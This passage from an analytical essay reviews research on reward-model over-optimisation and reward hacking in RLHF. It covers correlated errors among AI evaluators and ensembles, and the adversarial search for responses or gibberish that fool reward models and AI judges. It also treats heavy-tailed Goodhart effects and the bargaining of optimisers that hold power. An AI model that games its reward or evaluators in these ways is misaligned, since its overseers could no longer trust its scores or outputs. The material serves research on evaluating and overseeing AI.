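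The format also helps reconcile Chen's result with contrary evidence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) fitted a Gaussian copula to the errors of 12 models on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical test. The copula closely matched how often any given number of models failed on the same question, in all six combinations of run and sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are). Chen's account would predict only a small gap between the copula and the observed failures with 12 models and a set of options to guess from. But a common shock as large as the one in the worked example would have produced an obvious mismatch with as few as ten systems, so the close fit is evidence against a shock of that size on MedMCQA.

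### How much weight the count can bear

Chen's main result depends on 17 problems. The ratio of 2.5 has a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4, which accounts for chance in which problems the test included but not for grading errors. A wrong answer key is especially damaging to a measurement of β because it marks every correct model wrong on the same problem, producing the same pattern as a common shock. A grader that rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form can have the same effect.

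Either fault could be common enough to matter. The audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the questions on a different test from Chen's. The same proportion of faulty answer keys in a mathematics test could by itself account for a β of 0.052, but the audit doesn't show how many of Chen's 17 failures are genuine. If ten were not genuine, the observed rate would drop to about the rate predicted from the pairs, although that prediction would also fall somewhat. Chen also had to regrade every answer after an early grader shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The harder of the two mathematics tests had the lower β, which is a little odd, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain it.

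The programming test is better protected against faulty answer keys. Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, and allowed programs three times the official time limit so that slow but correct ones would pass. There were still five problems that none of the 18 models solved. That is a very small number, but a faulty key is a less likely explanation for these failures. On the free-response science questions, β depends on how many judges must approve an answer for it to count as right. It is 0.038 if one is enough and 0.241 if all must approve.

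The study also has a single author and covers only tasks with checkable answers. Chen released the graded results and the code, so others can recalculate the figures. I put little weight on the exact ratio of 2.5. But the proof that pairs do not determine β does not depend on the data, and the free-response tests give reasonable evidence that joint failures on hard problems are common enough to measure.

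### From hard problems to extreme outcomes

The problems in these tests are hard, but people wrote them as test problems, and no optimiser chose them for their high scores. A β of 0.052 therefore does not estimate how often several optimisers would overrate the same extreme outcome. It covers errors of fact and reasoning, and frontier models released since may solve some of the 17 problems. It also counts a problem as a joint failure whether the models all gave the same wrong answer or gave 67 different ones. That difference matters a lot for the compromise argument, because only different errors leave anything to bargain over.

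Correlations between pairs of systems on familiar cases, whether low or high, can't establish whether there is a class of outcomes that every system overrates. Testing the whole group at once measures joint failure directly, but still only on familiar cases. If a group never fails together in n randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper limit on β, the joint-failure rate, is about 3/n. Chen's 130 multiple-choice questions therefore can't rule out a rate of 2 or 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint failure, and an optimiser could still find an error that rare. Even then, the limit would apply only to cases like those in the sample, and extreme outcomes are by definition unlike them. Evidence about extreme outcomes has to come from experiments that search for high scores.

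## What optimisation does to systems that began in agreement

Companies that build language models routinely train a reward model on human preferences to score responses, then use it to train a second model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. Researchers can train several reward models on the same preferences and check whether models that agree on ordinary responses still agree on the ones that this optimisation produces.

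### From human preferences to optimised responses

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% probability of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. This makes scores from two reward models hard to compare. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small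 penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy writes a response with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most np, so best-of-16 makes a one-in-a-million response at most 16 times as likely.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can go much further. It usually maximises the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, so a small λ lets the policy move far from the original. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its score. With λ at 0.5, one extra point of score makes a response about 7 times as likely relative to other responses. With λ at 0.1 the factor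 is about 22,000, and with λ at 0.01 it is about 10⁴³. At that last setting, the policy can produce responses that it would almost never have produced before and that human raters never compared with any others.

### When a correlated proxy lowers the true reward

Optimising a reward model usually improves the true reward at first and then makes it worse, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A precise definition has to exclude scores that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, even though optimising that score would give terrible results.

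Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solve this with a reference policy, which might be ordinary human driving or a language model before any reward training. A score P counts as a proxy for the true reward V if the two have a positive correlation over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces:

E[(P − P̄)(V − V̄)] / (σ_P σ_V) = ρ > 0.

Here P̄ and V̄ are the averages under the reference policy, and σ_P and σ_V are the standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields a policy with a lower average V than the reference policy had. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short total commute. These are correlated in ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down once a learning algorithm optimised speed, and commutes became longer than under the reference policy. By this definition,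 if the true reward rises during optimisation and then falls only part of the way back, the policy is over-optimised but reward hacking has not yet occurred.

The definition does not require the proxy to be close to the truth everywhere, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. A bound on the error at every outcome, like the ε in the argument about harmless small errors, is therefore not available. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove what the correlation does guarantee. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, optimisation improves the true reward by at least

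ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²),

where m is the rise in the proxy's average and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed and ρ is 0.9. With 16 candidates, m is about 1.77 and χ² about 7.3, so the true reward improves by at least 0.7 standard deviations. With 64 candidates, m is about 2.34 and χ² about 31, and the lower bound drops to −0.1. These bounds describe the worst case, and most proxies would do better, but a correlation of 0.9 on familiar responses doesn't guarantee any improvement in a search of only 64 candidates.

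The same correlations are a poor guide to whether two proxies will agree. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward on the reference policy's responses, their correlation with each other on those responses must be at least 0.62, but there is no limit on how much they can differ on responses the reference policy never produces.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

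Eisenstein and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of what optimisation does to systems that began in agreement. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

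Among the 25 models, those of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out examples, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing between them. The smallest models picked the human-preferred Reddit summary 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the largest did so 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

Best-of-n separated them. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, the results were:

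| Candidates | Same choice, shared pretraining run | Same choice, different pretraining runs | Same choice by chance | Gain that models from other pretraining runs also registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% | 76% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% | 76% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% | 76% |

When choosing among 16 candidate responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time at every model size, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so changing only the fine-tuning seed understates how much reward models can vary.

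The last column comes from comparing two averages in the study. When one reward model picks the response, scores from models with other pretraining runs rise 76% as much as its own. This percentage hardly changes between 2 and 64 candidates. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of about 0.77 would behave this way and would also agree on 78% of choices between two candidates. Over this range, the reward models resemble the tennis players and their serves, because they choose different favourites but rate each other's highly.

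When a reward model chose summaries, other models from the same pretraining run registered about 89% of its gain. So roughly 11% of the gain was specific to the model's fine-tuning run, another 13% to its pretraining run, and 76% was common to all the reward models. The common part includes any real improvement in the summaries and any error that every reward model makes, and comparing the reward models can't separate the two.

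Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all when λ was small, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. This is also underspecification, but here the unfamiliar cases come from optimising the policy against one of the reward models.

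To see whether quality suffered, the researchers scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model of 11 billion parameters' class, T5-XXL, which was more accurate than any of the others. Its average scores for Reddit summaries were:

| Penalty λ | Trained on one 220M reward model | Trained on the average of five 220M models with different pretraining | Trained on one 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
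| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 |

With a single small reward model, weakening the penalty first improved the responses and then made them much worse. Averaging five models reduced this harm but didn't remove it. With the largest reward models, the score never fell, but that result is somewhat suspect because T5-XXL, which produced the score, was trained on the same preference data and may have the same biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, and found more over-optimisation.

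### Faults that all the reward models rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the optimised responses and found five ways the responses had drifted far from both the original policy and the human data. They measured each kind of drift in policies trained on single reward models and in a policy trained on the average of five reward models with different pretraining.

Training with the averaged reward doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage copied straight from the post. Human raters had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying. The reward models learned this weak tendency, and training exaggerated it far beyond anything in the data. Training capped summaries at 128 tokens, so these figures may understate how much both would have grown without that limit.

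Training made the assistant format more of its answers as lists. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, the share was roughly half for three of the five individual reward models, and also for their average. This fault is harder to explain than length, because the data showed no visible preference for lists that a reward model could have exaggerated. It also shows that averaging reward models can preserve a fault that only some of them share.

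On news summarisation, every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The reward was for staying faithful to the article, and a short, vague summary contains little that could be wrong. The same family of models had drifted towards longer outputs on the other task, which suggests that the direction of the shared error came from what the reward models learned to predict, not from their architecture.

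These policies are the closest example in the literature of several optimisers with slightly different values, each optimising for the outcome it ranks highest. Given 16 summaries, their reward models usually ranked different ones first, yet the policies all learned to write longer summaries. This fits the pattern in which optimisers make the same kind of error but differ in the details.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among reward models is a reasonable sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Neural networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, which would produce shared errors about length but would not by itself explain the lists.

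### A more hopeful result, and how it differs

Two months before that study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It used a method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton devised to avoid paying human raters. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human, labelling the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and its score serves as the true reward. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree.

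They trained five reward models at a time and compared three rules for combining the scores. The first took the average. The second took the lowest score, so a response scored well only if all five models rated it highly. The third took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models.

In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest reward-model score or penalising disagreement between the models produced no over-optimisation. Averaging the scores led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Combining five reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with using a single model. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the original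 policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the five models disagreed during training. The variance among their scores grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy optimised the average under noisy labels, but by only about 20% when disagreement was penalised. The policy trained on the average was evidently finding responses that some of the five models overrated and others did not.

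Coste and colleagues got the more favourable result even though their five reward models shared one pretrained base, saw identical data, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models that shared a pretraining run were less diverse than those that did not. The more important difference between the studies is what each could count as an error. Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the standard, so if it overrates long answers, five reward models that learn to do the same are counted as correct. Their simulation also used random label flips, which do not push every reward model in the same direction as human raters' biases do. The simulation is therefore a good test of whether combining reward models removes individual errors, but it provides little evidence about shared errors that come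 from people.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, looked for faults by reading the outputs, and trained each policy until it had largely stopped improving. They found smaller differences among the rules for combining reward models, and averaging was usually the best or close to it. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, outputs chosen using the largest individual reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the average of five models with shared pretraining and 90.0% for the average of five with different pretraining. In both studies, combining reward models helped.

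Gathering new preferences may reduce the remaining over-optimisation, because raters then judge the strange responses that the policy has learned to write. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with the same gold model. They collected fresh labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again, four times. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept all the earlier data, but a small amount remained after the fourth round under every design they tried. Their models were small, and the gold model's judgements, including its biases, again counted as the truth.

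### Evaluators from four model families

Reward models trained on the same preferences are bound to have something in common, so a fairer test would use evaluators from different developers and a task with a definite right answer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) come close to this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator, which did not see the right answer, would say yes when asked whether the model's answer was correct.

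At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to what training on the true answers achieved. When the researchers continued training far past that point with the model evaluating itself, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers and stock assurances that the answer must be right.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself, which kept changing during training, and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training, as before. According to the paper, the policy had learned templates that most of the evaluators scored highly even though the solutions were wrong.

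This result is more telling because the reward averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, which gives a single low probability a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. An ordinary average would be about 75%. To keep raising the reward, the policy had to avoid very low probabilities from any of the four, and it did so with wrong answers. The experiment is limited because it used small models on one kind of problem, one of the evaluators was the policy in training, and the errors were of fact rather than value. But accuracy was not judged by a gold model, so the fall in quality is clear.

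Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and slipped only slightly when it was 1%. On those problems, a wrong answer presented with a persuasive template presumably earned a low reward, which made the template a poor strategy overall.

Some errors also carry over between evaluators without joint training. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that responses tuned to raise one AI judge's scores also received the highest scores from three other judges.

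### Deliberate searches for weaknesses

Other researchers have searched for a reward model's mistakes directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked the largest models in any of these tests, three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They trained a policy to write responses that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges confirmed that the target had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, in order of size. Each model overrated a different kind of bad text. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly, and attacks on either of the larger models did not transfer to the other.

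Part of this result follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence that errors differ than it appears. The search rewarded text that the second reward model scored low, so it favoured errors specific to one model and would have passed over shared ones. When the target was the 340-billion-parameter model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter one, so a successful attack could hardly have transferred to it. The failure of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model to transfer to the larger one is better evidence, because that search used a different second model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if every reward model rates it highly.

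For comparison, they also trained policies for three times the best number of steps with no special search for disagreement. These policies produced a successful attack on only 18% to 24% of the prompts. In a simulated version of the test, such policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. All these reward models have large individual errors, but ordinary optimisation did not often reach them at this scale. It did lead to excessive formatting, the kind of fault that Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models share.

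In the simulated version, Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models predicts a bad response. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for the original policy's responses and −0.70 for responses that the search had produced. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign once optimisation has found an error that only one of the models makes, but it has almost no predictive value before that.

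In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce strings that a person would immediately recognise as nonsense, using only the target's score as a guide. The two targets were reward models from the same series. One was built on Llama and had ranked first on a public benchmark, and the other was built on Qwen.

| Average score | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
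|---|---|---|
| Random nonsense | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Optimised nonsense, most successful method | 43.8 | 16.9 |

Both reward models gave random nonsense a low score, but the search found nonsense that each scored far above a good answer.

The compromise argument depends heavily on whether the same nonsense scores highly with both reward models. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They searched against each model separately, and the highest-scoring patterns looked different. If the string that scored highest with the Llama-based model scored no better than random nonsense with the Qwen-based model, a rule that required a high score from both would reject it. But a search that used both scores at once might still find a string that both overrate. A search for images aimed at eight models together found one that worked on all eight.

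### Why shared errors meet no resistance

The decomposition Pᵢ = V + S + eᵢ helps explain these results. Two systems' scores for the same outcome differ by e₁ − e₂. The shared error S cancels, so comparing the two systems can reveal only their individual errors, however large S is.

A combining rule that penalises disagreement reduces the reward for individual errors but not for S, the error the systems share. This pushes the search towards outcomes that every system overrates. Coste and colleagues saw the effect on individual errors when a penalty kept disagreement almost constant. The four evaluators that endorsed the same wrong solutions are an example of shared error.

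Some evidence suggests that systems tend to disagree first and show shared errors later. Reward models from different pretraining runs choose differently in about a fifth of cases even with only two candidates, whereas the shared errors (longer summaries, lists and empty mathematical templates) came from many steps of reinforcement learning. But no study has tracked both kinds of error through one run with a trustworthy measure of quality, and a large shared error might appear early on a different task. Systems with a strong common bias could even grow more alike under optimisation, as they all approve the same bad outcome.

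In these experiments, information from outside the group counteracted the shared errors. This information came from correct answers to a few of the problems, a judge that had not learned from the same preferences, or people who read the outputs.

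## What combining several systems removes and what it leaves

In the two-feature example, the intended value of an outcome is a + 5 − (b − 1)², and b was always 1 in training. System 1 scores an outcome at a + 4.8 + 0.2b and chooses b = 100, while system 2 scores it at a + 5.3 − 0.3b and chooses b = 0. Their joint choice depends on how a designer combines the scores.

### Three rules for two systems

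The average of the two scores is a + 5.05 − 0.05b, so an optimiser of the average sets b to 0, where the true value is 14. This result is good by luck. Averaging adds the slopes, so the steeper one determines whether the average rises or falls with b. If system 2 had learned a slope of −0.1 instead of −0.3, the average would have risen with b and the optimiser would have set b to 100.

Nash bargaining selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over a default, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Suppose the default is a = 5 and b = 1, which both systems score at 10. With a = 10, system 1 gains 4.8 + 0.2b and system 2 gains 5.3 − 0.3b. The product is 25.44 at b = 0, 25 at b = 1 and lower for larger b, so bargaining gives b = 0, as averaging does. The two rules differ if b can fall as low as −100. Averaging then gives b = −100, where the true value is −10,186.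 Bargaining gives b ≈ −3.2, where the true value is about −2.4, because the product shrinks as system 1's gain approaches zero.

A third rule maximises the lower of the two scores. System 2's score falls as b rises above 1, and system 1's falls as b drops below 1, so the lower score is highest at b = 1. This is the best possible outcome, with a true value of 15, even though neither system learned the squared penalty. The rule works because the two scores agree in the typical region and their errors favour moving b in opposite directions from there.

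Taking the lower score also requires the scores to be comparable. Subtracting 5 from every score that system 1 gives leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lower score then peaks at b = 11, where the true value is −85. Reward models trained on preferences have the same problem.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the worst-case rule inside a single simulated robot. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and it keeps many other reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour in training. The training maps contained dirt, grass and targets, and the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that chose the route with the best worst-case score did so much less often. Maximising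 the average of the reward functions would have lost the benefit of keeping many, because their average is itself a single reward function. Of the three reference points the researchers tried for comparing scores, the average features from the training maps worked best.

If system 2 had learned a + 4.7 + 0.3b, it would still agree exactly with system 1 on every training case, but both errors would have the same sign.

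| Rule | Errors in opposite directions | True value | Errors in the same direction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | b = 0 | 14 | b = 100 | −9,786 |
| Nash bargaining from a = 5, b = 1 | b = 0 | 14 | b = 100 | −9,786 |
| Highest lower score | b = 1 | 15 | b = 100 | −9,786 |

Both systems now prefer a higher b, so any rule that respects a unanimous preference will choose b = 100. Penalising disagreement helps only if the penalty is large. Using the lower of the two scores is the same as subtracting half the gap between them from their average. In the same-direction case, the average rises by 0.25 per unit of b and half the gap rises by only 0.05, so the penalty would have to be more than five times half the gap to bring b back to 1. If the two systems had learned identical formulas, no penalty would work because there would be no disagreement to penalise.

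### More features than systems

Combining systems may fail even when their errors differ, if outcomes have many features. Suppose we add a feature c that also ranges from 0 to 100 and was always 1 in training. System 1's score rises by 0.2 per unit of b and falls by 0.1 per unit of c, while system 2's score falls by 0.3 per unit of b and rises by 0.4 per unit of c. The systems disagree about both features, but raising b and c together by one unit adds 0.1 to each score, so maximising the lower score sets both features to 100. If people dislike changes in c as much as changes in b, the true value of that outcome is −19,587.

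When features can move freely in either direction and there are at least as many untested features as systems, some combination of changes almost always raises every system's score. Adding more systems makes such a combination less likely, but only gradually. If the slopes are random, with each direction as likely as its opposite, Wendel's theorem puts the chance of such a combination at one half when there are twice as many systems as untested features.

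Real outcomes have a vast number of features, which may be part of why a single search found an image that fooled eight models at once. The premise that errors differ is weaker than it sounds, because a search can target the cases where the models' errors coincide.

### How much error averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what remains after averaging when an optimiser searches against the result. Suppose J evaluators make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their averaged error is

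σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

This is the formula for the simulated traders, written in another form. At ρ = 0.5, four evaluators leave 62.5% of the variance, and an unlimited number would leave 50%. Dividing the number of evaluators, J, by 1 + (J − 1)ρ gives the number of independent evaluators that would do equally well. At ρ = 0.5, that number is 1.6 for four evaluators and never exceeds 2, however many are added.

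*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs of responses and found an average error correlation of 0.206, which makes the panel worth only 3.51 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, the figure was 2.89. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models, so choosing different models helps somewhat.

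*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Much of their shared error was a bias in one direction. On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Averaging more judges with this bias would not remove it.

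### What the scores cannot reveal

Disagreement might seem to be a way to measure the remaining error. If disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, its expected value in Afrin and Shihab's model is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

once calibration has removed any constant differences between the evaluators. This quantity and the variance of the averaged error always add up to σ². With four evaluators, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, disagreement is 0.375 and the averaged error has a variance of 0.625. At ρ = 0.9, the figures are 0.075 and 0.925. For a given σ, evaluators that disagree less leave more error in their average.

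But the scores do not determine σ, so low disagreement could mean either that the evaluators are accurate or that they make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Adding any function h of the outcome to the intended value and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves every score unchanged, along with every statistic calculated from the scores.

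The same-direction systems, for example, give scores of a + 4.8 + 0.2b and a + 4.7 + 0.3b. If people wanted b to be as high as possible, both formulas would be nearly right, and b = 100 would be an excellent choice. Someone who had only the scores could not tell whether b = 100 was excellent or a disaster.

Information has to come from outside the combined systems, and it can bring errors too. Researchers often use a stronger judge's score as a stand-in for the truth and subtract it from the other judges' scores. Any noise in the stronger judge's score then looks exactly like an error the other judges share, as quirks in the human ratings could have in the résumé study.

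Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the errors against two independent standards and taking the covariance between the two sets of results. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, using one noisy standard gave an estimate as high as 1.626, while the two-standard method stayed at about 0.62. The method requires standards whose own errors are unrelated, and such standards may be scarce for questions of value. The researchers tried two reward models from different families as standards, and the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

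### How search uses up the benefit

An optimiser can find the remaining error by considering more candidates. Suppose K candidates have averaged errors with variance v, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds t is then at most e^(−t²/2v), so the chance that any of the K errors does is at most K times that. This limit falls below 1 once t passes √(2v ln K). Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset, the selected candidate's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. The average loss of quality compared with the best available candidate is at most twice that.

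With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limits are:

| Evaluators | v | Limit for 32 candidates | Candidates at which the limit reaches 2.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 256 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1,024 |

The last column shows that the extra evaluators provide little protection. An optimiser that searches 1,024 candidates against an unlimited panel faces the same limit as one that searches 32 against a single evaluator. The limits are somewhat loose, since the largest of 32 independent normal errors averages about 2.07, below the limit of 2.63.

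To test this on real models, Afrin and Shihab took five reward models from three families and compared all 31 possible panels. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept 120 of the problems for the final test. Selecting answers by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on other problems and 10.8% for the most successful combination rules. None of the rules was clearly better or worse than the plain average.

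Combining reward models made the selected answers' scores more accurate without making the answers much better. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8, and reduced the overstatement of the selected answers much more reliably. In a separate test with two answer-writing models, using a panel of four reward models instead of one particular model cut overstatement by 33% and 46%, but cut the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%.

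The test was hard for any rule, because the model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time. Only 41% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the model's 32 attempts. The researchers also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for real data, but with 80 pairs of answers, all 855 guarantees they calculated were too weak to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Their results also don't cover a policy that keeps training until it reaches regions where the evaluators' calibration fails, which is how an optimiser might reach the extremes.

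### When a few errors are enormous

The search limit depends on large errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, and one extreme error can outweigh everything else. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n errors can grow in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Raising n from 32 candidates to a million multiplies (log n)^(1/θ) by about 2 when θ is 2 and by about 16 when θ is 0.5.

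Some error distributions have even heavier tails. Suppose an evaluator overrates an outcome by more than t with probability t⁻³. The largest error among a million outcomes is then roughly 100. Averaging four evaluators with independent errors reduces it only to about 40, because a single enormous error is usually what makes the average large. Taking the lowest of the four scores reduces it to about 3, because all four errors exceed t with probability t⁻¹². The choice of rule therefore matters most when errors are heavy-tailed and independent. If all four evaluators share the same error, the largest error is about 100 under either rule.

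The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point can also fail when tails are heavy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if rewards under the original policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. With the t⁻³ tail, a policy that made errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 15, with a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that made errors above a million occur once in 100,000 cases would raise it by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed, the divergence needed for the same gain would grow with the size of the errors.

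Such a policy may be no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues also considered an optimiser that accepts any outcome scoring above a threshold, where the errors in the score are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted outcomes returns to the average across all outcomes. If the independent errors are light-tailed instead, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted outcomes rises without limit.

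Their theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In 16,000 sampled responses, one model's rewards looked roughly normal, and a direct search found only modest rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise report that common reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But familiar prompts are a poor test for extreme errors, and the later search for high-scoring nonsense found very large errors in a different reward model.

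Over-optimisation can also occur when errors are light-tailed. It shouldn't if the errors are also independent of true value, but it does occur in small reward models, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that the harm depends on how errors relate to true value as well as on the tail. In one of its cases, the largest errors occur where true value is lowest, so selecting for a high score selects for bad outcomes.

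Designers can cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues note that a cap can create a new error. In their example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Optimisers that can act on their own

An evaluator cannot influence how a designer uses its score. Optimisers that hold power can refuse a proposal, bargain over it or act alone, and which rule applies depends on these options.

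Suppose both of the original systems must consent to any change, and system 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It will offer a = 10 and raise b until system 2 would be no better off than under the default. The result depends heavily on what the default is:

| Default (b = 1) | True value of the default | Highest b that system 2 accepts | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 5 | 34.3 | −1,096 |
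| a = 5 | 10 | 17.7 | −263 |
| a = 9 | 14 | 4.3 | 4 |
| a = 10 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

A veto keeps b far below 100 in every row, but system 2 will accept a lot of what it dislikes in return for more of a. In the first three rows, people would have been better off with the default. The worse the default is for system 2, the more system 1 can extract, so system 1 also has a reason to use threats to make the default worse.

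Bargaining gives results between these extremes. If the default is a = 5 and system 1's gain has three-quarters of the weight, the outcome is b = 7.25, with a true value of −24. With equal weights, the outcome is b = 0.

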